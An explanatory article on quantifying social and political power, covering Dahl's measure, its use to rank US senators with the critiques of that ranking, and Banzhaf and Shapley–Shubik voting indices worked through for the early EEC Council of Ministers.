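# Measuring how much power an actor holds

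## What a measure of power has to specify

Power, in the social sciences and philosophy, is an actor's ability to affect what happens, whether by changing what other people do or by acting on the world directly. The actor may be a person, an office, a company, an army or a state. Writers have discussed power since Plato and Aristotle, but hardly anyone tried to quantify it until the 1940s and 1950s, when mathematicians and political scientists began to calculate how much say a voter or legislator has over a decision. Researchers have since devised measures for shareholders, states, dictators and software agents. The results often look incompatible, frequently because researchers designed the measures to answer different questions.

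It is more useful to ask how much power an actor has, over what, over whom, and in what circumstances than to ask whether the actor has power at all, because the answer to the second question is nearly always yes. Even a pedestrian can stop a car by stepping into the road. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl conceded that the President of the United States has some power over Congress, but added that saying so is not very useful. A President might be able to push through a tax bill but not a treaty, might sway senators of one party but nobody in the other, and might lose even that influence a month before an election.

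The philosopher Pablo Gilabert defines power as a matter of degree in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*. An agent has power with respect to an outcome, in given circumstances, to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. For example, two players may both be able to win a game, but one may be more likely to win when both try, so their power to win differs only in degree.

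### Dahl's difference of two probabilities

Dahl proposed a number for the degree. He began with a man on a street corner who commands all passing drivers to keep to the right. They do, and nobody would credit the man with power over them, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who waves traffic into a side street is another matter, because those cars would have gone straight on. Dahl's intuitive idea was that A's power over B depends on how far A can make B act differently from the way B would have acted anyway. He wrote the amount of that power as a difference:

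M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

The upright bar means "given that", w is an action by A, and x is a response by B. M, from the German *Macht*, is how much power A has over B with respect to x, by means of w. The second probability is the baseline, which is how likely x would be without A's intervention.

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays if left alone. If his professor mentions the book and politely asks him to read it, the chance is still one in a hundred, so M = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. If the professor threatens to fail Jones unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Only the means differs between the two calculations, so the professor's power over Jones has no single value until the means is specified. To find the most the professor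 could do, the natural choice is the largest M among the means open to him.

M runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when A always gets B to do what B would never have done otherwise, and 0 when A's action makes no difference. Most cases fall in between. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the President appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance without the appeal, M is 0.3. That is a substantial amount of power, even though the appeal is more likely to fail than succeed. M is negative when A's action makes the response less likely. Dahl imagined a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, which reliably makes the boy go swimming instead. The sign depends on which response the analyst counts as positive, and the actor's intention is only one way of deciding that.

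To guard against coincidence, A's action must also come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. Another of Dahl's examples shows why the order matters. A company president announces policies and gets instant compliance, but it turns out that the head of sales had suggested every one of them to him beforehand.

Even with both conditions in place, the formula can mislead, because a gap between two conditional probabilities is not always an effect. Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation. Suppose a union leader writes to the members only when a strike is already brewing. Strikes might follow 80% of the months with a letter and 10% of the months without one, which gives an M of 0.7 even if the letters changed nobody's mind. To measure power, an analyst has to read the two probabilities as the chances of the outcome if A acted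 and if A did not, with everything else the same. Dahl assumed this for Jones, whose surroundings stay fixed apart from the threat.

### The difference an actor makes and the return on a resource

M is a marginal quantity, but "marginal" has two meanings in discussions of power. An actor's marginal effect is the difference between the outcome with its action and the baseline. Its marginal return is the extra power it would gain from one more unit of a resource such as votes, shares or money. An actor can have a large marginal effect and almost no marginal return, or the reverse.

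Suppose a lobbying group wants a bill passed, and the chance of passage depends on its spending as follows (the figures are invented).

| Spending | Chance the bill passes | Marginal effect, against no spending | Marginal return on the last million | Is passage more likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0 | – | no |
| $1 million | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| $2 million | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | no |
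| $3 million | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | yes |
| $4 million | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 | yes |

If an observer calls the group powerful when its bill is more likely than not to pass, the group becomes powerful with the third million, even though that million raised the probability of passage by half as much as the first. The fourth million raises the probability further but doesn't change the classification. A worse problem is that the test ignores the baseline. A second group whose bill would have passed with probability 0.55 anyway, and which raises that to 0.57, counts as powerful with a marginal effect of only 0.02. Putting the threshold on M instead would fix this, but it would still hide how far above or below the threshold an actor is and what another million would do.

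Returns don't always shrink steadily as they do here. If a company has two shareholders, one who goes from 49% to 51% of the votes gains control of every majority decision, and the next ten percentage points add nothing to that control.

An actor's returns also depend on what other actors do. If the bill's opponents match every million, the group may end up back at 0.10. The political theorist Peter Morriss holds that reducing power to the resources that serve as its vehicle is a fallacy. Keith Dowding, also a political theorist, replies in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) that it is no fallacy if one measures resources relative to what others have, since the power of money depends on how money is distributed. Dowding's reply seems right for lobbying. It also means that one actor's bank balance is not enough to work out a marginal return.

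Thresholds are useful once the degrees are known. In *What Is Democracy (and What Is Its Raison D'Etre)?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2015) takes a democratic system to be one with substantial equality of political power, and treats "democratic" as a gradable adjective whose threshold shifts with the context. "Tall" works in a similar way, since people's heights do not depend on where we set the threshold for "tall", which is higher for a basketball team than for a class of children.

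### Base, means, scope, domain and baseline

Besides the two actors and the amount, a complete statement about power has to name several other things. The *base* is whatever A can draw on. For a President dealing with a senator, Dahl listed patronage, the veto, invitations to White House conferences, influence with the national electorate, and charm. The *means* is what A does with the base, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The *scope* is the set of matters or behaviours that A can affect: passing a bill, say, or letting a veto stand. The *domain* is the set of people affected. (Dahl himself used "domain" as another word for base, and wrote of the number of comparable respondents where others speak of the domain.)

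People often measure power by counting soldiers, money or votes, because these bases of power are much easier to count than the responses they produce. Dahl did not dismiss such work, but he argued that comparing bases measures power only to the extent that it supports an inference about the responses those bases can produce. A large army, for example, can produce little response if it cannot reach the battlefield.

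A study can fail if it leaves the scope vague. Dahl discussed one in which researchers gave leaders in a large southern city a list of forty names and asked which ten they would choose to decide on a project for the community. The researchers inferred from the answers that power formed a pyramid, with a few top leaders making the key decisions. But the question did not distinguish between local taxes, schools and attracting industry. The researchers could have gotten the same answers whether one clique ruled the city or different people ran each field.

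The domain needs the same care, because a simple head count ignores differences between the people in it. Dahl remarked that persuading 49 undergraduates to support federal aid to education is hardly equivalent to persuading 49 senators.

The baseline is the hardest part to specify, because no one observes it directly. Suppose a party whip can raise the chance that a senator votes for a bill from 0.2 to 0.9, so that M is 0.7. Now add a second whip, just as persuasive, who steps in whenever the first keeps quiet. The chance without the first whip is then also 0.9, so the first whip's M drops to zero, even though that whip is as persuasive as before. The second whip's M is zero too, yet together they raise the chance by 0.7. Whether the first whip's M should be 0.7 or 0 depends on whether the baseline lets other people react to that whip's silence.

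Gilabert notices this difficulty and suggests that without A's exercise of power the outcome would not have come about in exactly the same way. That preserves the claim that the first whip exercised power, but the whip's effect on the vote is still zero. An analyst has to choose the baseline to suit the question. The colleague should step in if the analyst wants to know what would happen if the whip resigned, and nobody should step in if the analyst wants to know how persuasive the whip is.

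### What power costs, and what refusal costs

Two actors can have the same M over the same response but differ in the costs involved. The economist John Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that a measure based only on changes in B's behaviour leaves out these costs. He wanted it to include the cost to A of acquiring or using the power, and the cost to B of not complying, which he called the *strength* of A's power over B.

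Suppose Jones's professor can carry out the threat to fail him by filling in a form, which takes time worth $50 (the dollar figures are invented). A professor at another college would have to defend the decision before an appeals board, which would take time worth $2,000. If Jones believes both threats, M is 0.98 in each case. But carrying out the threat would take the second professor time worth forty times as much, so that professor will presumably make fewer such threats.

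Jones values the holiday time he would spend reading the book at $200. He reads it when a professor threatens to fail him, because repeating the course would cost him $3,000 in fees. He also reads it when a milder professor threatens only to take off a few marks, a loss he values at $250. The amount of power is again about the same, but its strength is $3,000 in the first case and $250 in the second. If the professors assigned a longer book that took up time Jones values at $400, only the severe threat would still work. This difference could not have been predicted from M alone, estimated from the short book.

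Often B can also act against A. Jones might be able to complain to the dean, which would give the professor something to lose from a quarrel too. Harsanyi developed a different measure of strength for these two-sided cases, taken from bargaining theory. A companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (Harsanyi, 1962), extended the measures of both amount and strength to groups of many actors who hold power over one another.

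A measure of A's power could also subtract what A would lose by using it, on the grounds that A has no real power if using it would mean losing too much. Whether this is legitimate depends on what kind of power the measure is meant to describe.

### Kinds of power

*Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. *Power-to* is the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they affect other people. Matthew Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, argues that power-over implies power-to, since anyone who can make B do something can bring about the outcome in which B does it. Power-to does not imply power-over, since a person may be able to throw a rock twenty metres and have power over nobody. Dahl designed M for power-over, but the arithmetic also works for power-to if "outcome O occurs" replaces "B does x".

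Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, argues that power-to also refers to social relations, and that power-to and power-over are aspects of a single concept of social power. Mark Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, instead treats power as a "family resemblance" concept, a word for many related things with no single definition. A measure doesn't have to settle this, as long as it is clear whether the outcomes it covers are other people's actions or something else.

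The philosopher Rainer Forst limits power to influence over what other people take to be reasons for acting, so threatening someone with prison is an exercise of power but locking them up is not. Gilabert objects that dictators acquire rifles and cells partly to use them, and that a threat works only if the victim believes the dictator has the power to carry it out. A dictator who jails a dissident for ten years controls where the dissident lives without persuading them of anything. A measure confined to behaviour that A induces in B would miss this control. Gilabert's definition includes it, along with power over material things and over oneself.

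Holding power is also different from exercising it. The United States Congress can override a President's veto by a two-thirds majority, and it has that power even under a President who never vetoes anything. Similarly, salt is soluble even while it sits in a dry jar. Morriss uses the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of treating power as existing only when someone uses it.

In a chapter written with Manfred Holler, Braham concludes from this that a measure of an actor's power must leave out that actor's own preferences about using it. Their example is a Robinson Crusoe with a laptop, who can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera and would always rather read. They argue that he is still able to watch the opera, even though he never does. They would remove the opera from his options, and count him as less powerful, if a phobia made him unable to choose it under any circumstances,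 but not merely because he dislikes it. This argument counts against subtracting A's costs from A's power, at least for costs that A could bear but would rather not. Harsanyi's costs are more useful when listed separately beside M, where they help to predict whether A will act.

Power also differs from getting what one wants. Braham gives the example of a slave whose wishes always match the master's. The slave is never disappointed but may have no power. Counting how often an actor is on the winning side therefore measures success, which can come from luck.

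Economists who study bargaining tend to treat preferences differently. Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, assess a player's influence by how much the outcome changes when that player's preferences change. This is also a marginal effect, with a change in preferences replacing Dahl's action w. Players do not score higher just because they like the result. But the measure assumes that players act on their preferences, so it excludes moves a player would never rationally make, which Braham and Holler would count. The economists' approach looks better for forecasting a negotiation, and Braham and Holler's looks better for judging what a set of rules permits someone to do.

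Power that an actor holds but does not use can be broad or narrow, depending on the circumstances. Morriss separates *ability* from *ableness*. Pansardi explains that ability covers all the outcomes a person could bring about if certain conditions held, while ableness covers only those the person can bring about in current conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples "She can understand French", which describes a competence she keeps while asleep, and "she can understand French now that she's awake", which describes an opportunity. Likewise, a trained pilot without an aircraft has the ability to fly but lacks the ableness.

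The circumstances that matter for social power are largely other people. Braham and Holler exclude only the actor's own preferences and leave open how to treat everyone else's. Dowding thinks that strategic considerations, meaning what others have and how they will respond, are part of the essence of power. A measure of ability can vary or disregard the other actors, but a measure of ableness has to take them as they are, so it can rise or fall while the actor does nothing.

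Goldman's distinction between conditional and unconditional power makes this dependence explicit. An actor has unconditional power if it could settle the matter whatever others did, and conditional power if it could do so only if others behaved in certain ways. If a court requires a unanimous verdict from twelve jurors, each juror can block a conviction unconditionally by refusing to vote for it. To secure a conviction, a juror needs the other eleven to vote guilty. If the probability that all eleven do so is 0.7, the juror's guilty vote raises the chance of conviction from 0 to 0.7, and M is 0.7. If that probability is only 0.01, M is 0.01, even though the rules and the juror's conditional power are the same.

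Anyone who averages over other actors' behaviour has to say where the probabilities come from. They may come from past votes, which give a figure for a particular court in a particular period, or from an assumption about all the ways the others might vote, as in the voting power indices that mathematicians apply to councils and parliaments.

### When neither actor is more powerful

Comparing two actors is easy when the means, scope, domain and baseline are all fixed. Dahl supposed a probability of 0.6 that two-thirds of the Democratic senators would back a President's education proposal, whatever Dahl himself did. If Lyndon Johnson, then majority leader, supported the proposal, the probability might rise to 0.8. Johnson's M would then be 0.2 and Dahl's 0, so Johnson clearly ranks above Dahl.

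Power is hard to compare when the scopes or domains differ. Dahl could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon with a probability near one. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought one could not say which had more power, because there is no valid way to combine scope, number of people and change in probability into one scale. Counting responses does not solve the problem. If one father can get his son to bathe and brush his teeth, and a neighbour can get his own son to serve him breakfast in bed, the first father does not obviously have more power just because he gets two responses rather than one.

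The same problem arises within a single institution. Gilabert notes that which of two actors is more powerful may depend on the outcome. Suppose senator A can raise the chance of passing a tax bill by 0.4 and a foreign policy bill by 0.1, while senator B can raise them by 0.2 and 0.3. A cautious rule, which theorists call a dominance order, ranks one actor above another only if it has at least as much power over every outcome and more over at least one. This rule ranks neither senator above the other, but it doesn't rank them as equals either.

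Combining the matters into a single number requires a weight for each. If taxes and foreign policy each count for half, both senators score 0.25. If taxes count for 0.6, A leads by 0.28 to 0.24, but if they count for 0.4, B leads by 0.26 to 0.22. Observing the Senate further won't settle which weights are right, because they express how much each matter counts for the person asking. Dahl let the choice depend on the purpose of each study, and the ranking of United States senators he reported in the same article has separate lists for foreign policy and taxes.

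## Ranking United States senators by their effect on votes

Dahl applied his definition of power to the United States Senate. The second half of his 1957 article reports a ranking from an unpublished 1956 paper he wrote with James March and David Nasatir. They ranked the 34 senators, out of 96, who had served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, a period long enough to supply a reasonable number of recorded votes. They took the votes and the subject categories from the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac* and ranked the senators separately on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy.

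### How they built the score

Dahl began with the record he would have liked to have. Before each vote, a senator works for the measure, works against it, or does nothing. Call the Senate's chance of passing the measure p₁ in the first case, p₂ in the second and p₃ in the third. By the formula in the previous section, the senator's power is p₁ − p₃ when he works for a measure and p₃ − p₂ when he works against one. Dahl added the two:

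M* = (p₁ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₁ − p₂

The baseline, p₃, cancels out. This was convenient because a roll call shows who voted for and against a measure but not who sat idle beforehand. However, without p₃, M* doesn't show whether a senator is better at blocking measures or at promoting them. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.4, M* is 0.4 whether the senator is good only at blocking (p₃ = 0.8), only at promoting (p₃ = 0.4), or to some degree at both.

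Nobody had eight years of records of what senators did before votes, so the three researchers treated each senator's vote as a sign of the outcome he had worked for. Suppose a senator favours 50 motions, of which 40 pass, and opposes 50, of which 20 pass. His score is 40/50 − 20/50 = 0.4.

Scores like this are hard to compare when senators vote on different sets of bills. For the ranking itself, the researchers therefore compared senators two at a time. Dahl's illustration was Walter George of Georgia against William Knowland of California. With invented figures, the chance that a measure passes might look like this:

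| | George in favour | George opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowland in favour | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Knowland opposed | 0.7 | 0.1 |

George's support goes with a rise of 0.6 in the chance of passage, and Knowland's with a rise of only 0.2, whichever side the other senator is on. The rule ranked one senator above another only if his support went with the larger rise both when the other was in favor and when the other was opposed. In ordinary cases, it is enough to compare the chances of passage when the two senators disagree. George ranks higher because the chance is 0.7 when he is in favor and Knowland is opposed, but 0.3 when their positions are reversed.

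Thirty-four senators form 561 possible pairs, but the researchers tabulated only 158 for foreign policy and 206 for taxes. For most pairs, the two senators' relative positions must therefore depend on how each compared with other senators.

### Who came high and low

George ranked first on taxes and fifth on foreign policy, which fit his reputation as perhaps the most powerful man in the Senate. Few other senators ranked high on both lists.

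| Senator | Place on foreign policy | Place on taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Walter George (Georgia) | 5 | 1 |
| Carl Hayden (Arizona) | 1 (tied) | 22 (tied) |
| Warren Magnuson (Washington) | 1 (tied) | 27 (tied) |
| Olin Johnston (South Carolina) | 19 | 20 |
| Eugene Millikin (Colorado) | 23 (tied) | 2 |
| Harry Byrd (Virginia) | 29 | 4 |
| Pat McCarran (Nevada) | 34 | 7 |

Only George, Clyde Hoey and Burnet Maybank were in the top third of both the tax and foreign policy lists. Six of the twelve senators in the top group on taxes were in the bottom group on foreign policy. The rank correlation between the lists is about −0.3, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. A single ranking would hide these differences. For example, McCarran's two places average 20.5 and Johnston's average 19.5, but Johnston was middling on both subjects while McCarran was near the top on one and last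 on the other.

Committee seats are one possible explanation. Six of the 34 senators had spent at least five years on the Finance Committee, which handles taxes, and all but Hugh Butler of Nebraska were in the top group on taxes. Six had served at least that long on the Foreign Relations Committee, and four of them were in the top group on foreign policy and none in the bottom one. A committee seat may well give a senator influence over colleagues. But committees also decide which bills reach the floor, so their members may rank high just because they vote on more bills that they like and that are ready to pass.

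### Senators who follow the winner

Dahl himself pointed out the score's most serious flaw, which is that a senator can score 1.0 without changing anyone's vote. Suppose a senator takes no position in advance, correctly guesses which side will win, and joins it. If 60 of 100 motions pass, he votes for those 60 and against the other 40. All the motions he favours pass and none of those he opposes do, so his score is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. Dahl called him a chameleon and said that in this case the Senate has power over the senator.

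A *satellite* is a chameleon who follows one person. In Dahl's hypothetical example, Hoey always copies George. Hoey would then rank as high as George without influencing anyone.

Comparing senators in pairs removes one source of error because it judges both on the same measures and accounts for where the other stood. But it doesn't correct for chameleons. Whenever a perfect chameleon disagrees with a colleague, the chameleon's side wins, so he ranks above everyone he disagrees with. A perfect satellite never disagrees with his leader, which leaves two cells of the table empty. The satellite and his leader can then be ranked only by comparing each with other senators, against whom their records are identical.

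Dahl's solution was to count a chameleon's vote as doing nothing. Since M* does not use cases in which a senator does nothing, the researcher could drop these votes and calculate the score from the rest. Suppose that the senator who scored 0.4 had really worked for only 20 motions, of which 14 passed, and against only 20, of which 10 passed. His corrected score would be 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. But a researcher would know which votes to drop only by watching the senators before the roll call, and Dahl thought such observations would probably never exist in large numbers. He doubted that any other institution would have them if the Senate, with its unusually open and well-kept records, did not.

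Even with complete records, a senator who works hard only for bills that are going to pass anyway would still get a high corrected score, like the union leader in the previous section.

### Opinions that look like influence

A senator can also score highly without watching his colleagues if his opinions are near the middle of the chamber. MacRae and Price (1959), in *Scale positions and "power" in the senate*, objected that scores on Dahl's measure reflect where senators stand on a left-right scale.

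To illustrate the problem, suppose five senators, A to E, are ordered from left to right, and none of them influences any other. Four motions would move policy to the left. A alone supports the first, A and B the second, A to C the third, and A to D the fourth. Another four would move policy to the right. E alone supports the first, D and E the second, C to E the third, and B to E the fourth. A motion needs three votes to pass.

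| Senator | Favoured motions that pass | Opposed motions that pass | Score | Share of results the senator's own vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| D | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 |

The last column shows the actual marginal effect of each vote, which is how often the result would change if that senator switched and the others did not. A's vote would change the result as often as B's, yet A scores 0 and B scores 0.5. In a chamber of 96, one vote decides very few results, so the values in the last column would be close to zero, but the scores would still run from 0 at the edges to 1 in the middle.

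Dropping the chameleons' votes wouldn't help, because C is sincere. C could make a speech for every motion C supports, persuade nobody, and still score 1.0.

This probably explains much of the difference between Dahl's two lists. William Langer of North Dakota, who ranked 31st on foreign policy, had been one of only two senators to vote against the United Nations Charter in 1945. Liberals such as Wayne Morse and Harley Kilgore, who tied for last on taxes, were in the middle group on foreign policy. A senator whose views are close to the majority's on one subject and far from them on another will rank differently on the two lists even if he influences no one. The lists are therefore good evidence that senators' success varied with the subject, but weaker evidence that their influence did. A fairer test would compare senators with similar opinions, only some of whom sat on the relevant committee.

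### Rival definitions of power

The five-senator example also shows that it was unclear what the score was meant to measure. Each of the five has some power over the result but none over the other senators. Dahl's formal definition concerned one actor's effect on another, but his ranking used each senator's effect on the Senate as a whole, and the Senate's actions include that senator's own vote.

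Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions of power and found at least four different meanings among them. Dahl's definition was close to that of the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright, who measured the force A can exert on B, minus B's resistance. The sociologist Georg Karlsson measured the gap between the best and worst outcomes that A can impose on B. March measured how far an actor can narrow the range of possible outcomes. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used only the voting rules to calculate each voter's chance of casting the vote that completes a winning majority.

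Riker then imagined three people with equal chances of influencing an outcome and no chance of influencing one another. Shapley and Shubik's measure gives each of them a third of the power. March's gives no number but makes the three equal. Dahl's, Cartwright's and Karlsson's measures give everyone zero. A person's power can even rise on one measure as it falls on another. Someone with a great ability to punish others scores highly on Karlsson's measure, but may lose control over outcomes if the others form a coalition against the threat.

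Riker traced the disagreement to two ideas of cause. In the first, which resembles a recipe, A causes B if people can bring about B by bringing about A. In the second, the cause of B is the full set of conditions that are necessary and sufficient for it. Dahl's measure mostly follows the first idea and Shapley and Shubik's the second. Riker said his first impulse was to banish the word "power". Failing that, he wanted definitions of power to move towards the second idea, though he accepted that the first suits questions like how a President can control Congress.

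In a 1968 encyclopedia entry, Dahl objected to this proposal, citing the sociologist Hubert Blalock. Outside a laboratory, one event rarely occurs if and only if another does, and many of the relevant variables are matters of degree. In *Various Concepts of Power* (1976), Wittman argued that several of the approaches Riker had called contradictory are equivalent. He conceded, however, that ranking actors by their ability to harm an opponent does not always give the same order as ranking them by their ability to win when they and the opponent disagree.

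The recipe seems to be the right idea for ranking senators, because someone deciding which senator to lobby wants to know what will change if that senator takes up the cause. But Riker's argument means that a senator's effect on colleagues and the effect of the senator's own vote need separate numbers.

Dahl's 1957 article ends with a dialogue about a related dispute. One speaker proposes giving up the general concept of power and labelling the measures "Power 1", "Power 2" and so on. The other answers that people need the concept to see what is wrong with each measure. The chameleon example supports the second speaker's view, since a score of 1.0 looks absurd only to someone who already has an idea of what the score should measure.

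### What a roll call leaves out

The problems described so far concern how to interpret recorded votes. But between 1891 and 1994, only about 8% of the bills that became law had a recorded vote in the Senate, and many other proposals never reached a vote of any kind.

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that researchers who study decisions see only one of power's "two faces". The other is the power to limit decisions to safe issues, so that threatening proposals never come up. They were mainly criticizing Dahl's later research on city politics, but their argument applies just as well to the Senate ranking.

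A committee chair's power can even lower his score. Suppose the senator who scored 0.4 becomes a chair. Of the 50 motions he opposed, 30 failed on the floor. If he instead blocks 20 of those 30 in committee, they never reach a vote. The roll calls then show him opposing only 30 motions, of which 20 pass, so his score drops from 0.4 to 0.8 − 0.67 = 0.13.

Power can also have an effect without anyone exercising it. In his encyclopedia entry, Dahl described a senator who regularly votes as he thinks the President would like, because he hopes for a federal judgeship if he loses his seat. The President has not asked for anything and may not have noticed. A measure based on the effects of the President's actions will show no effect, although the senator's votes depend on what the President could do for him. Dahl admitted that this leads to a paradox. If the senator gets his judgeship, an observer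 who records only the exercise of power will conclude that the senator controlled the President.

In *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2021) goes further than Bachrach and Baratz. He argues that the powerful may shape what people want, leaving them with no grievance to put on an agenda. If voters in a poor state have come to see low taxes on large estates as natural, their senators will never face a demand to raise them, and researchers will find no record of conflict.

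Defenders of studying decisions asked how anyone could establish that a non-event had taken place, since an issue may be missing from the agenda because someone suppressed it or because hardly anyone cared about it. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that they had to answer this, and studied anti-poverty policy in Baltimore to show that researchers could observe such suppression. Part of Dahl's own answer was that a chain of causes has many links, and he thought it unfair to blame a study for explaining one link rather than another, provided it says which one. He also warned that if power depends on what people believe others intend, a researcher studying anticipated reactions might find as many power structures as there are people with different beliefs.

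The defenders' question is a strong challenge to Lukes, because it is very hard to show what people would have wanted under other influences. It is a weaker challenge in the case of the committee chair, because Congress records which bills members introduce and which committees receive them. A researcher can count the bills that die in committee and ask who wanted them to fail.

### Isolating a senator's own effect

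Volden and Wiseman (2018), in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate*, scored every senator in each Congress from 1973 to 2015. The scores follow the bills that a senator sponsors through committee, onto the floor and into law, and give more weight to important bills. Volden and Wiseman found the Senate more egalitarian and individualistic in its lawmaking than the House of Representatives, where rank matters more. The scores cover stages that roll calls miss, and a chameleon who sponsors nothing gets no credit. But they still measure success, so a senator gets credit for a popular bill that might have become law under another sponsor's name, and one who specialises in stopping other people's bills will look ineffective.

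To estimate a senator's own effect, a researcher needs an event that changes what the senator does without changing the bills or colleagues' opinions, and a sudden illness might be one. In an invented example, a senator's close allies vote with the senator's known position 60% of the time when the senator is at work and 52% of the time during an unexpected absence. Over the same votes, support for that position falls from 50% to 47% among senators who have little to do with the absent senator. The bills presumably account for about three points of the allies' eight-point drop, which leaves five points as the senator's effect on them. The estimate is sound only if the two groups would otherwise have responded alike to the bills. It also misses influence that continues during the absence, since allies who still fear or admire the senator may not change their votes.

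The Senate has had at least one change of this sort. On 24 May 2001, James Jeffords of Vermont announced that he would leave the Republicans, become an independent and side with the Democrats on organisational votes. His switch gave the Democrats control of an evenly divided Senate mid-session, while nearly everything else stayed the same. *The Jeffords switch and legislator rolls in the U.S. Senate* (2015) uses roll calls from before and after the switch to study how majority status affects each party's members, particularly how often they are "rolled", meaning that a measure passes over their opposition. This comes much closer to Dahl's baseline than his own scores did, because the same senators appear with and without the majority. However, it isolates the effect of controlling the Senate, not the persuasiveness of any senator. Jeffords could change which party ran the chamber without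 changing any colleague's mind.

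## Luxembourg's vote in the European Council of Ministers

A senator's voting record reflects both influence and opinions. Power can also be measured without that record, by calculating how often a voter could change the result under the rules alone. Political scientists call this an a priori measure, and one of their favourite examples is Luxembourg.

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began in 1958 with six member states, whose governments made decisions together in a Council of Ministers. West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Under the Council's best-known voting rule, used until 1972, a proposal passed if it received at least 12 of the 17 votes.

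A voter is pivotal when changing its vote would change the result. Luxembourg would have been pivotal only if the other states in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because all the other weights were even. So although Luxembourg had about 6% of the votes, its vote could not affect any decision under this rule.

### Two ways of counting pivotal votes

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, published the simplest a priori measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. A voter's Banzhaf measure is the fraction of the possible combinations of the other members' votes in which that voter's own vote would decide the outcome. In this Council, the other five states can vote yes or no in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so each state's measure is a multiple of 1/32.

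France is pivotal when the other states in favour have between 8 and 11 votes. Leaving Luxembourg aside, five groups of states meet this condition: Germany and Italy alone; Germany and Italy with just one of the Netherlands and Belgium; and Germany or Italy with both the Netherlands and Belgium. Luxembourg can vote either way in each case without changing whether France is pivotal, which makes ten patterns. France's measure is therefore 10/32, and Germany and Italy have the same. Belgium is pivotal only when the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large states are in favour. Three groups meet this condition, and Luxembourg can again vote either way, which makes six patterns. Belgium and the Netherlands therefore each have a measure of 6/32.

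These figures are also values of Dahl's M if every pattern is equally likely. The proposal passes in 12 of the 32 patterns when France votes yes and in 2 when France votes no, a difference of 10/32.

*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) describes a way to put a price on voting power. Suppose you will gain £1 million if the Council passes a proposal and lose £1 million if it doesn't, and you have no idea how the ministers will vote. It would be worth paying up to £312,500 to control France's vote, but nothing to control Luxembourg's.

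Shapley and Shubik had proposed a different measure in 1954, in which the states join the yes side one at a time, in random order. The pivotal state is the one whose votes bring the total to 12 or more, and a state's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. Luxembourg is never pivotal, so its place in the order doesn't matter, which leaves 120 possible orders of the other five states. The table counts those in which France is pivotal.

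| States that join before France | Groups of this kind | Orders for each group | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both other large states | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| One large state and both middle ones | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Both other large states and one middle one | 2 | 6 | 12 |

A pair can come before France in two orders, and the two remaining states can follow in two, which makes four orders. A group of three can come before France in six orders, with one state left to follow. France is pivotal after one pair and four groups of three, which gives 4 + 24 = 28 of the 120 orders and an index of 14/60. Belgium is pivotal after any of three groups of three, which gives 18 orders and an index of 9/60.

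| State | Share of the votes | Banzhaf measure | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 0.235 | 10/32 = 0.313 | 14/60 = 0.233 |
| Netherlands, Belgium (each) | 0.118 | 6/32 = 0.188 | 9/60 = 0.150 |
| Luxembourg | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ partly because the Banzhaf measure gives every group the same weight, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives each group size the same total weight. Four states form six pairs but only four groups of three, so each pair counts for less in the index. One of France's five groups is a pair, while all three of Belgium's have three members, so France's lead over Belgium shrinks from 5:3 on the Banzhaf measure to 14:9 on the index.

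A more important reason is that the two measures suit different questions. Felsenthal and Machover interpret the Banzhaf measure as a voter's influence over whether proposals pass, and the Shapley–Shubik index as a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. The shares must add up to 1, but influence has no fixed total.

The contrast is clearest when every member has a veto, as all six did during a transition period that ended in 1965. Each state is then pivotal only if the other five all vote yes, so its Banzhaf measure is 1/32. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 1/6, because the last state to join is always pivotal and each is equally likely to be last. One sixth is a sensible forecast of each government's share if the six are dividing a fund and nobody gets anything until all agree. The Banzhaf measure is the one to use if a government wants to know how often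 its vote will decide whether a proposal passes.

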